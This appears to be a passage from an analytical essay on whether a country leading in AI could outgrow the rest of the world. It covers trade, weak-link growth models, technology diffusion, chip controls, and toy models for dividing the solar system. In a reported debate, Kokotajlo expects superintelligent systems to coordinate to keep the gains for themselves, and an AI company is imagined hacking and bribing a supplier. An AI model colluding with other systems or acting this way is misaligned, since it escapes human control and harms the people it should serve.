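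This is why he requires the leader to start with more than half of world output. It could then refuse any trade that narrowed its lead, since it would outgrow the others even without trading. A leader that starts with a quarter probably can't bargain its way up to half, because without a deal its share would shrink towards nothing. The United States has traded from a strong position for a century without reaching half.

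A bloc could start with a majority. Davidson's figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which add up to 50.5%. The bloc would lose that majority if one mid-sized member left. Even if everyone stayed, its lead would grow slowly. On Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 50.5% has only about 55% after growing tenfold and 75% after growing a hundredfold, and it has to grow a thousandfold to pass 95%. The gap between the economies of 60 and 40 widened much sooner because it was larger at the start.

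The 75% bloc is no easier to assemble. It would have to include China, India, Russia and the European Union, and they would have to trade freely with one another for long enough to affect the outcome. Otherwise, a leader with less than half of world output could outgrow each of them separately, provided it was bigger than any bloc they did form. The leader therefore needs 50% of world output only if everyone else unites against it.

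### The cost of cutting off trade

A single number for output doesn't show that an economy needs thousands of different things, and that no country makes them all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. The Council on Foreign Relations article *AI's Economic Winners* points out that China needs chips from the American company Nvidia, while Nvidia depends on rare minerals whose supply China dominates. The American and Chinese governments have been using these dependencies against each other.

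Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be expensive and supposes that every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's remaining output, and it would soon recover at the growth rates he has in mind. An economy growing at 30% a year would recover in about four years, and one doubling every year would recover in about 19 months. He thinks gradual separation is more plausible, with the leader's output growing more slowly for a while but never falling.

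The reply works only if the losses are about equal. Suppose the leader starts with 55% of output and its output falls to a third, while everyone else's falls only to a half. The leader then has 45% of what remains, and under Davidson's equation its share shrinks into insignificance. A leader would therefore want to know which side depends more on the other. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page collecting the research group's work on the subject, China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply. No comparable figure covers minerals, batteries or motors, where American dependence on China is heavier.

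VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, quoted Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization, as saying that dividing the world into two trading blocs could cost up to 7% of global output in the long run, and that developing countries would suffer double-digit welfare losses. A leader growing at 30% a year would make up a 7% loss in about three months. But the estimate is for today's economy split into two large blocs, with plenty of trade inside each. A single country that tried to make everything itself would lose more.

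### Britain's rise

For a country to go from a quarter of world output to half, its share has to grow faster than any great power's has in a long time. The Great Divergence was the period when industrial countries pulled away from the rest, and in 2026 White House economists asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI might bring a second one. Davidson uses the same precedent. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%.

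Multiplying America's 25% share of world output by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's instead. That ratio is now 1 to 3. An eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving America 73% of the total (his footnote has 72%). For China, whose share he puts at 20%, the ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two thirds of the total.

But the footnote dates Britain's rise from 1% to 8% to 1500–1900, and most historians start the industrial revolution in the second half of the eighteenth century. On Maddison's estimates, Britain already had about 3% of world output in 1700 and peaked at about 9% around 1870, so industry could explain a roughly threefold rise. A threefold rise would take the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's from 1:3 to 1:1. The United States would then have half of world output, which is exactly the threshold,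 and getting there at Britain's pace would take more than a century.

Raising a country's share of world output from 3% to 9% also differs from raising it from 25% to 50%. A small country can sell to a much larger world and buy food and cotton from it, as Britain did, but a country that produces half of world output has proportionally fewer outsiders to trade with. Voronoi's *How Economic Power Shifted Over 200 Years* (2026) puts the whole British Empire at nearly a quarter of world output at its nineteenth-century height, and the American share at a peak of 29.7% during the Second World War, when many competing economies had been devastated. The British precedent shows that a technological lead can shift shares substantially without the leader conquering its main rivals, although Britain did conquer many other peoples during that period.

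### Why many economists expect less

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. The economist Daron Acemoglu is at the low end, and the Council on Foreign Relations article quotes him as expecting AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. A leader with a growth advantage of that size would need more than 8,000 years to go from 25% to 99% of the total.

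Acemoglu made that estimate in 2024, about much weaker AI. A more serious challenge to the third premise comes from economists who grant that AI may become extremely capable but still expect it to speed up growth slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a chain of essential tasks, where doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. In a simple version with two tasks, output is 1/(1/Y1 + 1/Y2), where Y1 and Y2 are the amounts of each. With 2 units of each task, output is 1. If AI makes the first task unlimited, output rises to just 2, because people still do only 2 units of the second.

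Jones and Tonetti then try to measure this in practice. Machines have improved at the tasks they do at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs, so most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks to machines that keep getting better. If American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving just as fast. The estimate depends on a list of which tasks were automated and when. Jones and Tonetti compiled it by querying ChatGPT, and they call this measurement "heroic".

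In the model, growth speeds up in every case because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

History gives this view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relates Jones's observation that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth stayed at around 2% throughout. Computers made some tasks almost free, but people still had to do the others. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes in its abstract that growth will not accelerate until the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

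Physical tasks may be the last to be automated. Moravec's paradox is an old observation in robotics that perception and movement are harder for machines than chess. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo and shows that if even one essential physical task stays impossible to automate, the economy will still need human labour, however much computing power it has. This result depends on the assumption that such a task exists, and nobody has identified one that robots can never do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research, where growth slows unless AI systems keep becoming both more capable and more efficient to run.

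Electricity supply can also limit growth, regardless of skill. The IMF (2026) describes electricity generation and grid capacity as critical variables for whole economies now that AI uses so much power, and warns that shortages could delay AI's spread. Data centres also need land, water, copper and planning permission. A leader with a million robot engineers would still have to wait for transformers until its robots could make them, and production would then depend on the supply of copper.

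People who expect faster growth mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, notes that growth rises to 13% by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Historical data can't settle it, because past machines replaced people only at particular tasks, whereas an AI that could do everything people do, combined with equally capable robots, would leave no tasks that had to wait for a human. Davidson's argument starts once such AI and robots exist, while most of Jones and Tonetti's simulation covers the period before then.

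Weak links slow the laggard as well as the leader, so they help the laggard less than they might seem to. The third premise depends on a gap between the two, and weak links affect when that gap opens. In the model's fast case, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. A leader that removed them five years before anyone else might gain very little over the preceding decades and then nearly everything in those five years. The laggard would see nothing alarming in the growth figures until it was late.

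Weak links could also raise a laggard's income. When AI makes thinking cheap, whoever owns the inputs that are still scarce can charge more for them. If a country has copper mines, spare electricity or many skilled builders, its share of world output, measured at market prices, might fall much less than its share of the world's computing power. This would last until the leader found a substitute.

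### Shares and growth in late 2026

The IMF's October forecasts, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put American output for 2026 at $32.6 trillion, Chinese output at $21.6 trillion and world output at $128 trillion. The United States would therefore produce about 25.5% of the world total and China about 17%, a little below the fifth that Davidson assumed. If the ratio of China's output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, China would produce 62% of the total.

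These figures use market exchange rates. After adjusting for China's lower prices, its economy has been larger than that of the United States since 2017, according to Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*. Frankel, a Harvard economist, prefers exchange rates for comparing power abroad, because a country competing for a naval base in the Pacific has to pay in dollars or yuan at the going rate. He adds that the price-adjusted figures are unreliable, since one survey cut the estimate of China's output by 40% and a later one raised it by 21%. But the adjusted figures may suit Davidson's argument better, because a country building power stations and robots at home pays home prices. The equation implies that the larger economy grows faster, which would be the United States at exchange rates but China after adjusting for prices. The adjustment also lowers the share of world output produced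 by the United States and its listed allies from just over half to under 40%.

The American lead in computing power is far wider. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power this year as Nvidia. New capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

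Private investment in AI is just as lopsided. In 2025 it was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to the website *US vs China*, which draws on Stanford's AI Index. This ratio overstates the difference because it excludes government spending, which is large in China. The Council on Foreign Relations put Chinese government spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology at about $900 billion over a decade. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, which could matter more as data centres run short of power.

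None of this has yet produced a growth gap in America's favour. The IMF expects the American economy to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, and the world economy to grow 3.1% and then 3.4% (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Its July forecasts put China's growth at 4.6% (Investment Executive, *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year*). America is growing half as fast as China, even though it has most of the world's AI computing power and China has a tenth. If that gap persisted, China's output would catch up with America's in about 18 years at constant exchange rates. Frankel doubts that this will happen for many decades, if ever, because China's population has peaked and its productivity growth has slowed.

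The American economy grew strongly in the latest quarter. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official release, puts annualised growth at 4.3% from July to September, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. AI spending visibly contributed. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports from the first estimate that investment in information-processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%. But Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much of the equipment was imported, which reduces its contribution to American output, and that growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. The chart in Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% one quarter later, and 0.2% by the end of that year.

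The IMF doesn't expect a break from the trend soon. *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性*, an article in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报 (2026), reports that the IMF modelled a case in which investment in AI pays off well and early. In that case, output in 2029 is only 0.6% higher than in the main forecast for the world and 0.7% higher for China, so China's share of world output barely changes.

Ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against Davidson's growth curve, because the curve is nearly flat at the start. An economy that begins at 3% growth would be growing at 4.3% after ten years, a rate the United States has often reached without AI. It would be growing at 7.5% after twenty years and 30% after thirty. Jones and Tonetti's slow case looks much the same over the first decade. A laggard that waited to identify its rival's path from growth figures would lose most of the time it had to respond.

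## Whether the leader can keep new industries to itself

The laggard's easiest response is to copy what the leader invents. Copying suits new industries better than any other part of the growth frontier, because a rival can open a second robot factory without taking the first, whereas only one country can build on a given lunar ridge. For new industries, the fourth premise, that the leader could claim most of the frontier, therefore depends on how quickly technology spreads. Japan and China each spent decades catching up largely by adopting existing technology. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), lists the pace of diffusion among the main technical uncertainties about AI and national power.

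### How technology leaks out

The most ordinary channel is trade. If the leader sells robots abroad, the laggard can buy some, directly or through a third country. If those robots can build other robots, the laggard gains a new industry without copying anything. To prevent this, the leader would have to give up foreign sales, and a leader with a quarter of world output has most of its potential customers abroad.

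The laggard can also learn by taking the robots apart. In the essay for Forethought, Davidson says it is unrealistic to stop another country from getting even one chip, phone or robot to dismantle. But dismantling a product reveals more about its design than about how to make it, so an engineer can study the circuits on a chip without learning how to print them.

Access to AI models is a newer channel for technology to spread. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit the companies' efficiency. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes the American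 response: a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also points out that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. The surest way to prevent it is to stop selling access abroad, which would be expensive. A RAND study cited by the Council on Foreign Relations found that American models received 93% of visits to the main American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025.

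Publication can reveal a lot even without technical detail. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a graph showing that its scores rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Most Chinese labs go much further and publish their code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits this openness with keeping them close to the frontier although they have few chips. A leader that banned publication would also cut off its own universities and start-ups. If China led, it would have to close a system in which outside developers have already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

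Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, so refusing to hire foreigners would seriously harm either country's AI research. Rivals can also obtain knowledge without the leader's consent, through espionage. The security company Recorded Future (2025) considers it almost certain that China will keep using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent to catch up in AI. A leader can separate its teams and lock down its computers, but doing so would slow its own researchers. Davidson suspects that spying and hacking account for only a small minority of diffusion, and that sales and publication matter more.

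### Davidson's case and Kokotajlo's reply

Davidson expects new industries to spread widely beyond the leader by default. After AGI the leader will have an enormous supply of AI labour, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers. If the leader is the United States, most of these are abroad, so American AI systems will end up telling workers in, say, Germany how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Competing AI companies will want this business, and a government that forbids it might hand it to their Chinese rivals. The new robots will then be in foreign countries, where they will build the next generation of robots.

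This argument is weaker if China leads. China already produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, so its AI companies would need foreign factories less.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed in the discussion of the essay. He argued that foreign engineers, working at human speed, would need months or years to take a product apart, understand it and set up their own production. If the leader were making progress 100 times faster than normal, the product would be obsolete by then. He also expected leaks to mostly stop once AI systems did the research, because hardly any humans would know the secrets and spies would have almost no one to recruit.

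Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention 100-fold but copying by less, given that a copier starts with more clues. Davidson was assuming that other countries would also have powerful AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that they would not. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if Germany, France and Brazil all had their own superintelligent labour. So the dispute is mostly about how good the lagging country's AI would be.

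Suppose human engineers need two years to copy a certain machine. A leader working at 100 times today's pace makes 200 years' worth of progress in that time. If the laggard has AI that speeds up copying tenfold, it finishes in about ten weeks, while the leader makes 20 years' worth of progress. If the laggard's AI speeds up copying 100-fold, it finishes in about a week and is two years' worth of progress behind, just as a copier would be today.

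Suppose the laggard's AI is six months behind the leader's. If the leader's research speed has doubled in those six months, from 50 times the normal pace to 100, the laggard can copy the machine in two weeks, but its copy will be four years out of date by the normal pace of research. That would be a nuisance but would not shut the laggard out of the industry. If the leader instead went from the normal pace to 100 times that in the same six months, the laggard is still working at the normal pace. Kokotajlo expects something close to this. In *AI 2027*, when the leading project's algorithms are improving 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that on such a path Germany might well be too slow to catch up using Chinese AI.

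But being far ahead in ideas for six months doesn't give a country most of the world's output, because it still has to build the factories. Suppose the leader starts with 25% of the world's productive machinery, and the amount everyone else has doesn't grow until they get equally good AI.

| Time for the leader's machinery to double | Leader's share after six months |
|---|---|
| One year | 32% |
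| Three months | 57% |
| One month | 96% |

To get from a quarter to more than half in six months, the leader has to double its machinery in less than four months. If it fails, it faces a larger group of countries with AI as good as its own was when it started building. Davidson's best guess is a doubling time of about a year right after AGI. He agreed that a leader that passed half within six months could outgrow the rest, but found it hard to say whether doubling times would fall below three months that soon. Kokotajlo thought there was between a 5% and 50% chance that superintelligent AI would design and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months.

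Davidson ran a similar calculation for a single AI company trying to outgrow the rest of the world. If the company had a trillion dollars' worth of machinery and a nine-month lead, it would have to double its machinery every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He doubted this would happen, but less firmly after the discussion, because software may improve for some time before the nine months begin.

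Other countries may be able to use the leader's AI instead of their own. Davidson pointed out that if two American projects are closely matched, each has a reason to rent its best model to German companies, whose engineers can then use it to copy American machines. A single company that both built the AI and made the products would be much more likely to refuse to rent out its model. Kokotajlo doubted that competition would help for long, because he expected superintelligent systems to be good at coordinating to keep the gains for themselves.

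### Ownership and location

If American AI runs a robot factory in Germany, who gets the money depends on who owns the factory and how much it pays for the AI. Suppose the factory produces robots worth €100 million a year. If an American company owns it, the output counts as German and Germany can tax it, but the profits belong to American shareholders. If a German company owns it and pays €60 million a year for American AI, that €60 million is an American export, and at most the remaining €40 million counts as German output. Davidson's scenario allows for either kind of ownership. He thinks the German owner may keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete to supply the factory, but a single AI company charging monopoly prices might take most of them.

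Germany could still tax what happens on its territory. Davidson points out that if most manufacturing is outside the United States, other governments could tax more than a quarter of world output. Kokotajlo agrees that they would collect a lot of money but doubts that it would buy them much. The leader could keep its best AI and machines for itself, sell the second-best, and refuse any sale that might help a rival settle space. American companies could also use their profits to buy factories abroad, and over time own both the AI and the machines it directs.

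A nuclear-armed laggard is in a stronger position than Germany here. Any factory on its soil becomes one of its existing holdings, whoever owns the shares. The laggard could tax the factory more heavily or seize it, and the leader could hardly send troops to get it back. Its courts could also refuse to enforce the leader's patents, which would then be worth little there. But the leader's companies would foresee this and would probably put their best machines somewhere else.

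### What ASML could hold out for

ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is a good test case for how much a foreign supplier could demand. If the leading AI company wanted better machines quickly, it would do best to combine its AI with ASML's experience. ASML could ask for a large share of the profits, and Davidson noted that if the offer was poor, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up.

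Kokotajlo thought the AI company would get around ASML. It could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers to work for it and build its own machines within six months. It could also hack ASML for its data and bribe its staff. Davidson replied that companies like ASML keep their secrets on computers with no internet connection and in employees' heads. He added that ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so starting again from the suppliers would take months even with superb AI. He thought the strongest argument was that the leader might stop anyone else from developing comparable AI for years, for instance by sabotage, so ASML would have nobody else to wait for.

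ASML's bargaining power depends on having a second buyer, and most ways of removing that buyer are hostile. Replacing the suppliers peacefully would be slow at today's pace. Taiwan's TSMC has committed $165 billion to as many as six plants in Arizona, yet the Council on Foreign Relations article projects that the United States will have only about 28% of leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2032. Japan makes roughly 90% of certain chemicals that every chip factory needs. AI might shorten those timetables a great deal, but for a leader in a six-month race, paying the suppliers would be quicker.

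### The lag in late 2026

Six months is close to the lag that testers measure. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI (2026) later found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, estimated a lag of about eight months for China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

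The lag also varies with the skill. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, completed an average of only 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

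Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. In October it scored 55 on a widely used index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), most likely because American companies had released better models in the meantime. Ahmed reports that the Chinese lag may now grow to as much as nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

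Some reports suggest the gap is closing altogether. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). The lag could still be several months, because a small difference in test scores can take months to make up. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

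DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of fast copying. DeepSeek reproduced and improved on American training methods, and released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took about a fifth as much computing power to train as GPT-4 had two years earlier, and it scored considerably higher. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored slightly higher than R1, though within the margin of error. The episode supports Davidson's claim that a copier needs to see very little. It is weaker evidence about physical industries, since DeepSeek was copying software and already had the chips to run it.

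### What chip controls have done

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the result as a large and growing Chinese deficit in computing power, which Chinese developers try to reduce by smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* (2026). Chinese chipmakers cannot easily fill the gap because "they can't get the volume," the consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent.

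The controls have not clearly widened the lag in model quality, which is about the same as before or somewhat shorter. It might have been shorter still without them. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu blamed the controls for holding back innovation, although one analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy American chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names limited capital as a second constraint. The chip shortage also gave Chinese companies a reason to become efficient and to share their models, and DW (2026) attributes their turn to open models partly to the American controls.

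Chip controls would probably matter more after AGI. A laggard might copy the leader's best model within a few months, but it would still need chips to run it, and each running copy is in effect a worker. The United States could run about seven copies for every one in China, judging by their shares of the computing power sold since 2022 (72% and 10%). Having fewer copies would limit the laggard's output even if its AI were just as good.

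### How much exclusion, and whether it is coercion

The faster the leader builds, the less it has to exclude others for the argument to hold. If its factories double every month, it can keep its best AI at home for half a year and then stop worrying about copies. If they double every year, it has to hold back its technology for much longer, while its own companies lose foreign sales and other countries' AI catches up. It would have to restrict finished products and AI services as well as chips, and keep its suppliers from dealing with the laggard. Nothing like this exists today. American AI companies sell to most of the world, and President Trump has approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is two generations old.

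A bloc of countries would find it easier in one respect to keep new industries to itself, because it could include the factories in Germany and the ASML machines. But technology could leak from more places, and the members might distrust one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together. He also thinks a single country could avoid the problem, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. Finally, he suggests that a small group might seize power in the leading country and impose restrictions that ordinary politics would resist.

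Whether exclusion counts as coercion depends partly on what the laggard already has. A laggard that has never had the leader's robots is no worse off when the leader declines to sell them, but one that runs its hospitals on the leader's AI would suffer badly if it lost access. It also depends on whether the leader demands something in return. The European Union's 2023 regulation on economic coercion covers trade measures that a foreign country uses to make the EU or a member state change a policy. A leader that refuses to sell and demands nothing falls outside that definition. International law is similarly permissive. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention, though it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries.

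So the leader would not be coercing the laggard if it kept its inventions secret and forbade its own companies to export them. If growth were slower, the leader would also have to stop foreign companies from supplying the laggard. American rules already restrict some foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology. A company in Taiwan or the Netherlands that must choose between its Chinese customers and its American tools is under pressure, even if the leader has not threatened the laggard.

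Stopping the laggard from copying is harder to call peaceful. According to UDLAP, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that illicitly train on American models. Such a threat is compellence. Kokotajlo expects a leader with superintelligent AI to go further and look for ways to slow its rivals, through political manoeuvring or weapons. Using weapons against a nuclear-armed laggard would mean attacking projects on its own soil, where its nuclear threats are most believable.

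## Why space could settle the balance

A laggard can copy the leader's solar collectors, but once the leader has filled an orbit with them, the laggard has to find somewhere else to put its own. Most of the places that nobody holds are in space, and so is nearly all the energy.

### The sunlight that misses the Earth

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled as far as the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth catches only what falls on a disc of its own radius R, which has an area of πR². Its share of the sunlight is therefore

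πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6,371 km and d at 149.6 million km, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under half a billionth.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, puts the Sun's total output at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. About 170,000 terawatts of that reaches the Earth (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and people use about 20 terawatts. A state that collected one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would have more than 200,000 times as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight.

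Everything a nuclear arsenal now protects is on Earth, which receives only that half a billionth of the Sun's energy. If output followed energy, a laggard could keep all its territory and still end up with a negligible share of total output. But output might not follow energy that closely. Davidson's figure of a billionfold increase assumes that raw materials don't run short, and economists who worry about weak links would add that some other input probably will.

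### Why growth on Earth runs into heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 20 terawatts comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, which hardly affects the climate. A hundred times as much would be about 4 watts per square metre. That is roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and it would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. Energy use would rise a hundredfold in about 150 years at 3% growth, or in about 15 years at 30%.

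In the earlier example, where the leader grows at 30% a year and everyone else at 3%, the leader's share of world output rises from 25% to 90% in 12 years. World output is then about 11 times today's, and the extra waste heat is still small. So Davidson was probably right that one country could get very far ahead without leaving Earth. Getting to 99% takes another nine years, by which time the leader alone produces 140 times what the whole world produces now. If each unit of output still needed as much energy as it does today, the waste heat would warm the planet by more than 4°C.

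The leader could put this off in several ways. Solar panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but covering a tenth of all land with good ones would supply only about 30 times today's energy use. The leader could also reflect some sunlight back into space to make room for its own heat. An economy that was mostly software might need much less energy per unit of output. None of these would help for long if the economy doubled every year or two.

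The heat would affect everyone, including the laggard. If the leader's factories warmed the laggard's farmland by 4°C, they would damage the laggard's existing holdings, which nuclear threats protect best. The leader would therefore have both a political and a physical reason to move its industry off the planet.

### Making a lead permanent, and making it larger

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson makes two claims about space that depend on different things.

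He argues that space could make a temporary lead permanent, even if states claim it only in proportion to their output. If the leader produces 90% of total output purely because its technology is better, a laggard with the same land and minerals would reduce that share to 50% by catching up. But if the two have already divided the solar system nine to one, the laggard would stay at 10% even after catching up. The essay *How to make the future better* makes the same argument and adds that a single company could also make its lead permanent this way.

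Davidson also suggests that space could enlarge a lead if a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. He notes that other countries might refuse to let the leader take so much if they realised it would go on to dominate them. But the leader might be able to credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, and arriving first might bring large advantages. He leaves open whether a leader could take that much. Two toy models show what the answer depends on.

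### Toy model 1: a contest between unequal states

Suppose states divide up space according to their output raised to some power m. A leader that produces a fraction s of world output, against a single rival that produces the rest, gets

sᵐ / (sᵐ + (1 − s)ᵐ)

of everything in space. Economists use formulas like this for lobbying and lawsuits, where the side that spends more tends to win more. If m is 1, each side gets a share equal to its share of output. As m rises, the contest gets closer to winner-takes-all.

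| Leader's share of output | Share of space if m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 65% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 92% |
| 75% | 75% | 96% | 99.9% |

For a leader with 60% of output to get 99% of space, m would have to be above 11. A high m also hurts a leader that starts small and faces all the others acting together. With 25% of output and m at 3, such a leader gets less than 4% of space. If the other 75% of output is instead split among ten equal states that each claim for themselves, the leader gets 79%. As with trade, a leader with a quarter of world output does well only if the others stay divided.

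If latecomers can easily go somewhere else, m will be low. The solar system has more than a million known asteroids, and a state that finds one occupied can move on to the next.

Scarce sites would increase the leader's advantage in space. The Moon's south pole, for example, has only a few ridges in almost constant sunlight, next to craters that probably hold ice. Solar collectors close to the Sun shade those further out. Every rocket from Earth has to pass through low orbit, so a state that controlled low orbit could keep latecomers out of everything beyond it. Fixed costs would also increase the leader's advantage, because a state that cannot afford a good reusable rocket may get close to nothing, even if many asteroids are unclaimed.

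The formula uses total output, but the outcome depends on how much of that output a state spends on space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a state might win by investing far more in space manufacturing than others would consider sensible, or while its rivals were too busy trying to survive on Earth. A state might also expand slowly and quietly from mines and factories it already had in space. The laggard could also try this. If it has 40% of world output and spends 5% of that on space, while the leader has 60% and spends 1%, the laggard spends more than three times as much. With m at 1, it would get 77% of space. A nuclear arsenal might help, since a state that feels safe from invasion can spend less on its army.

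Governments could also agree to keep m low by dividing space in fixed proportions, which would be easier before anyone knew who was going to win. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a race to land the first people on Mars or put up the first permanent buildings on the Moon could establish lasting uncooperative habits, but says that delaying such projects may require more international agreement than governments can reach.

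### Toy model 2: a head start

Suppose that only timing matters, not total output. The leader puts self-replicating machines in space, and the laggard puts equally good ones there later. Both sets double at the same rate until everything is claimed, and each state keeps what its machines occupy. With a six-month head start and a doubling time of one month, the leader is six doublings ahead, so it ends up with 64 times as much as the laggard.

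| Doubling time | Leader's share after a six-month head start | After a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 59% | 80% |
| Three months | 80% | 99.6% |
| One month | 98.5% | Over 99.99% |

The laggard's machines multiply as fast as the leader's, so the ratio between them stays the same. The laggard could close the gap if the leader's growth slowed first, which might well happen, since machines that have used up the nearest material have to travel further for more. The laggard could also land more machines at the start, but to cancel a lead of six doublings it would need to land 64 times as many as the leader did.

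Whether today's gap in AI matters in space therefore depends on how fast such machines could multiply. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by about six months. A six-month delay would leave the laggard with 41% of the solar system if the machines doubled in number every year, but with 1.5% if they doubled every month.

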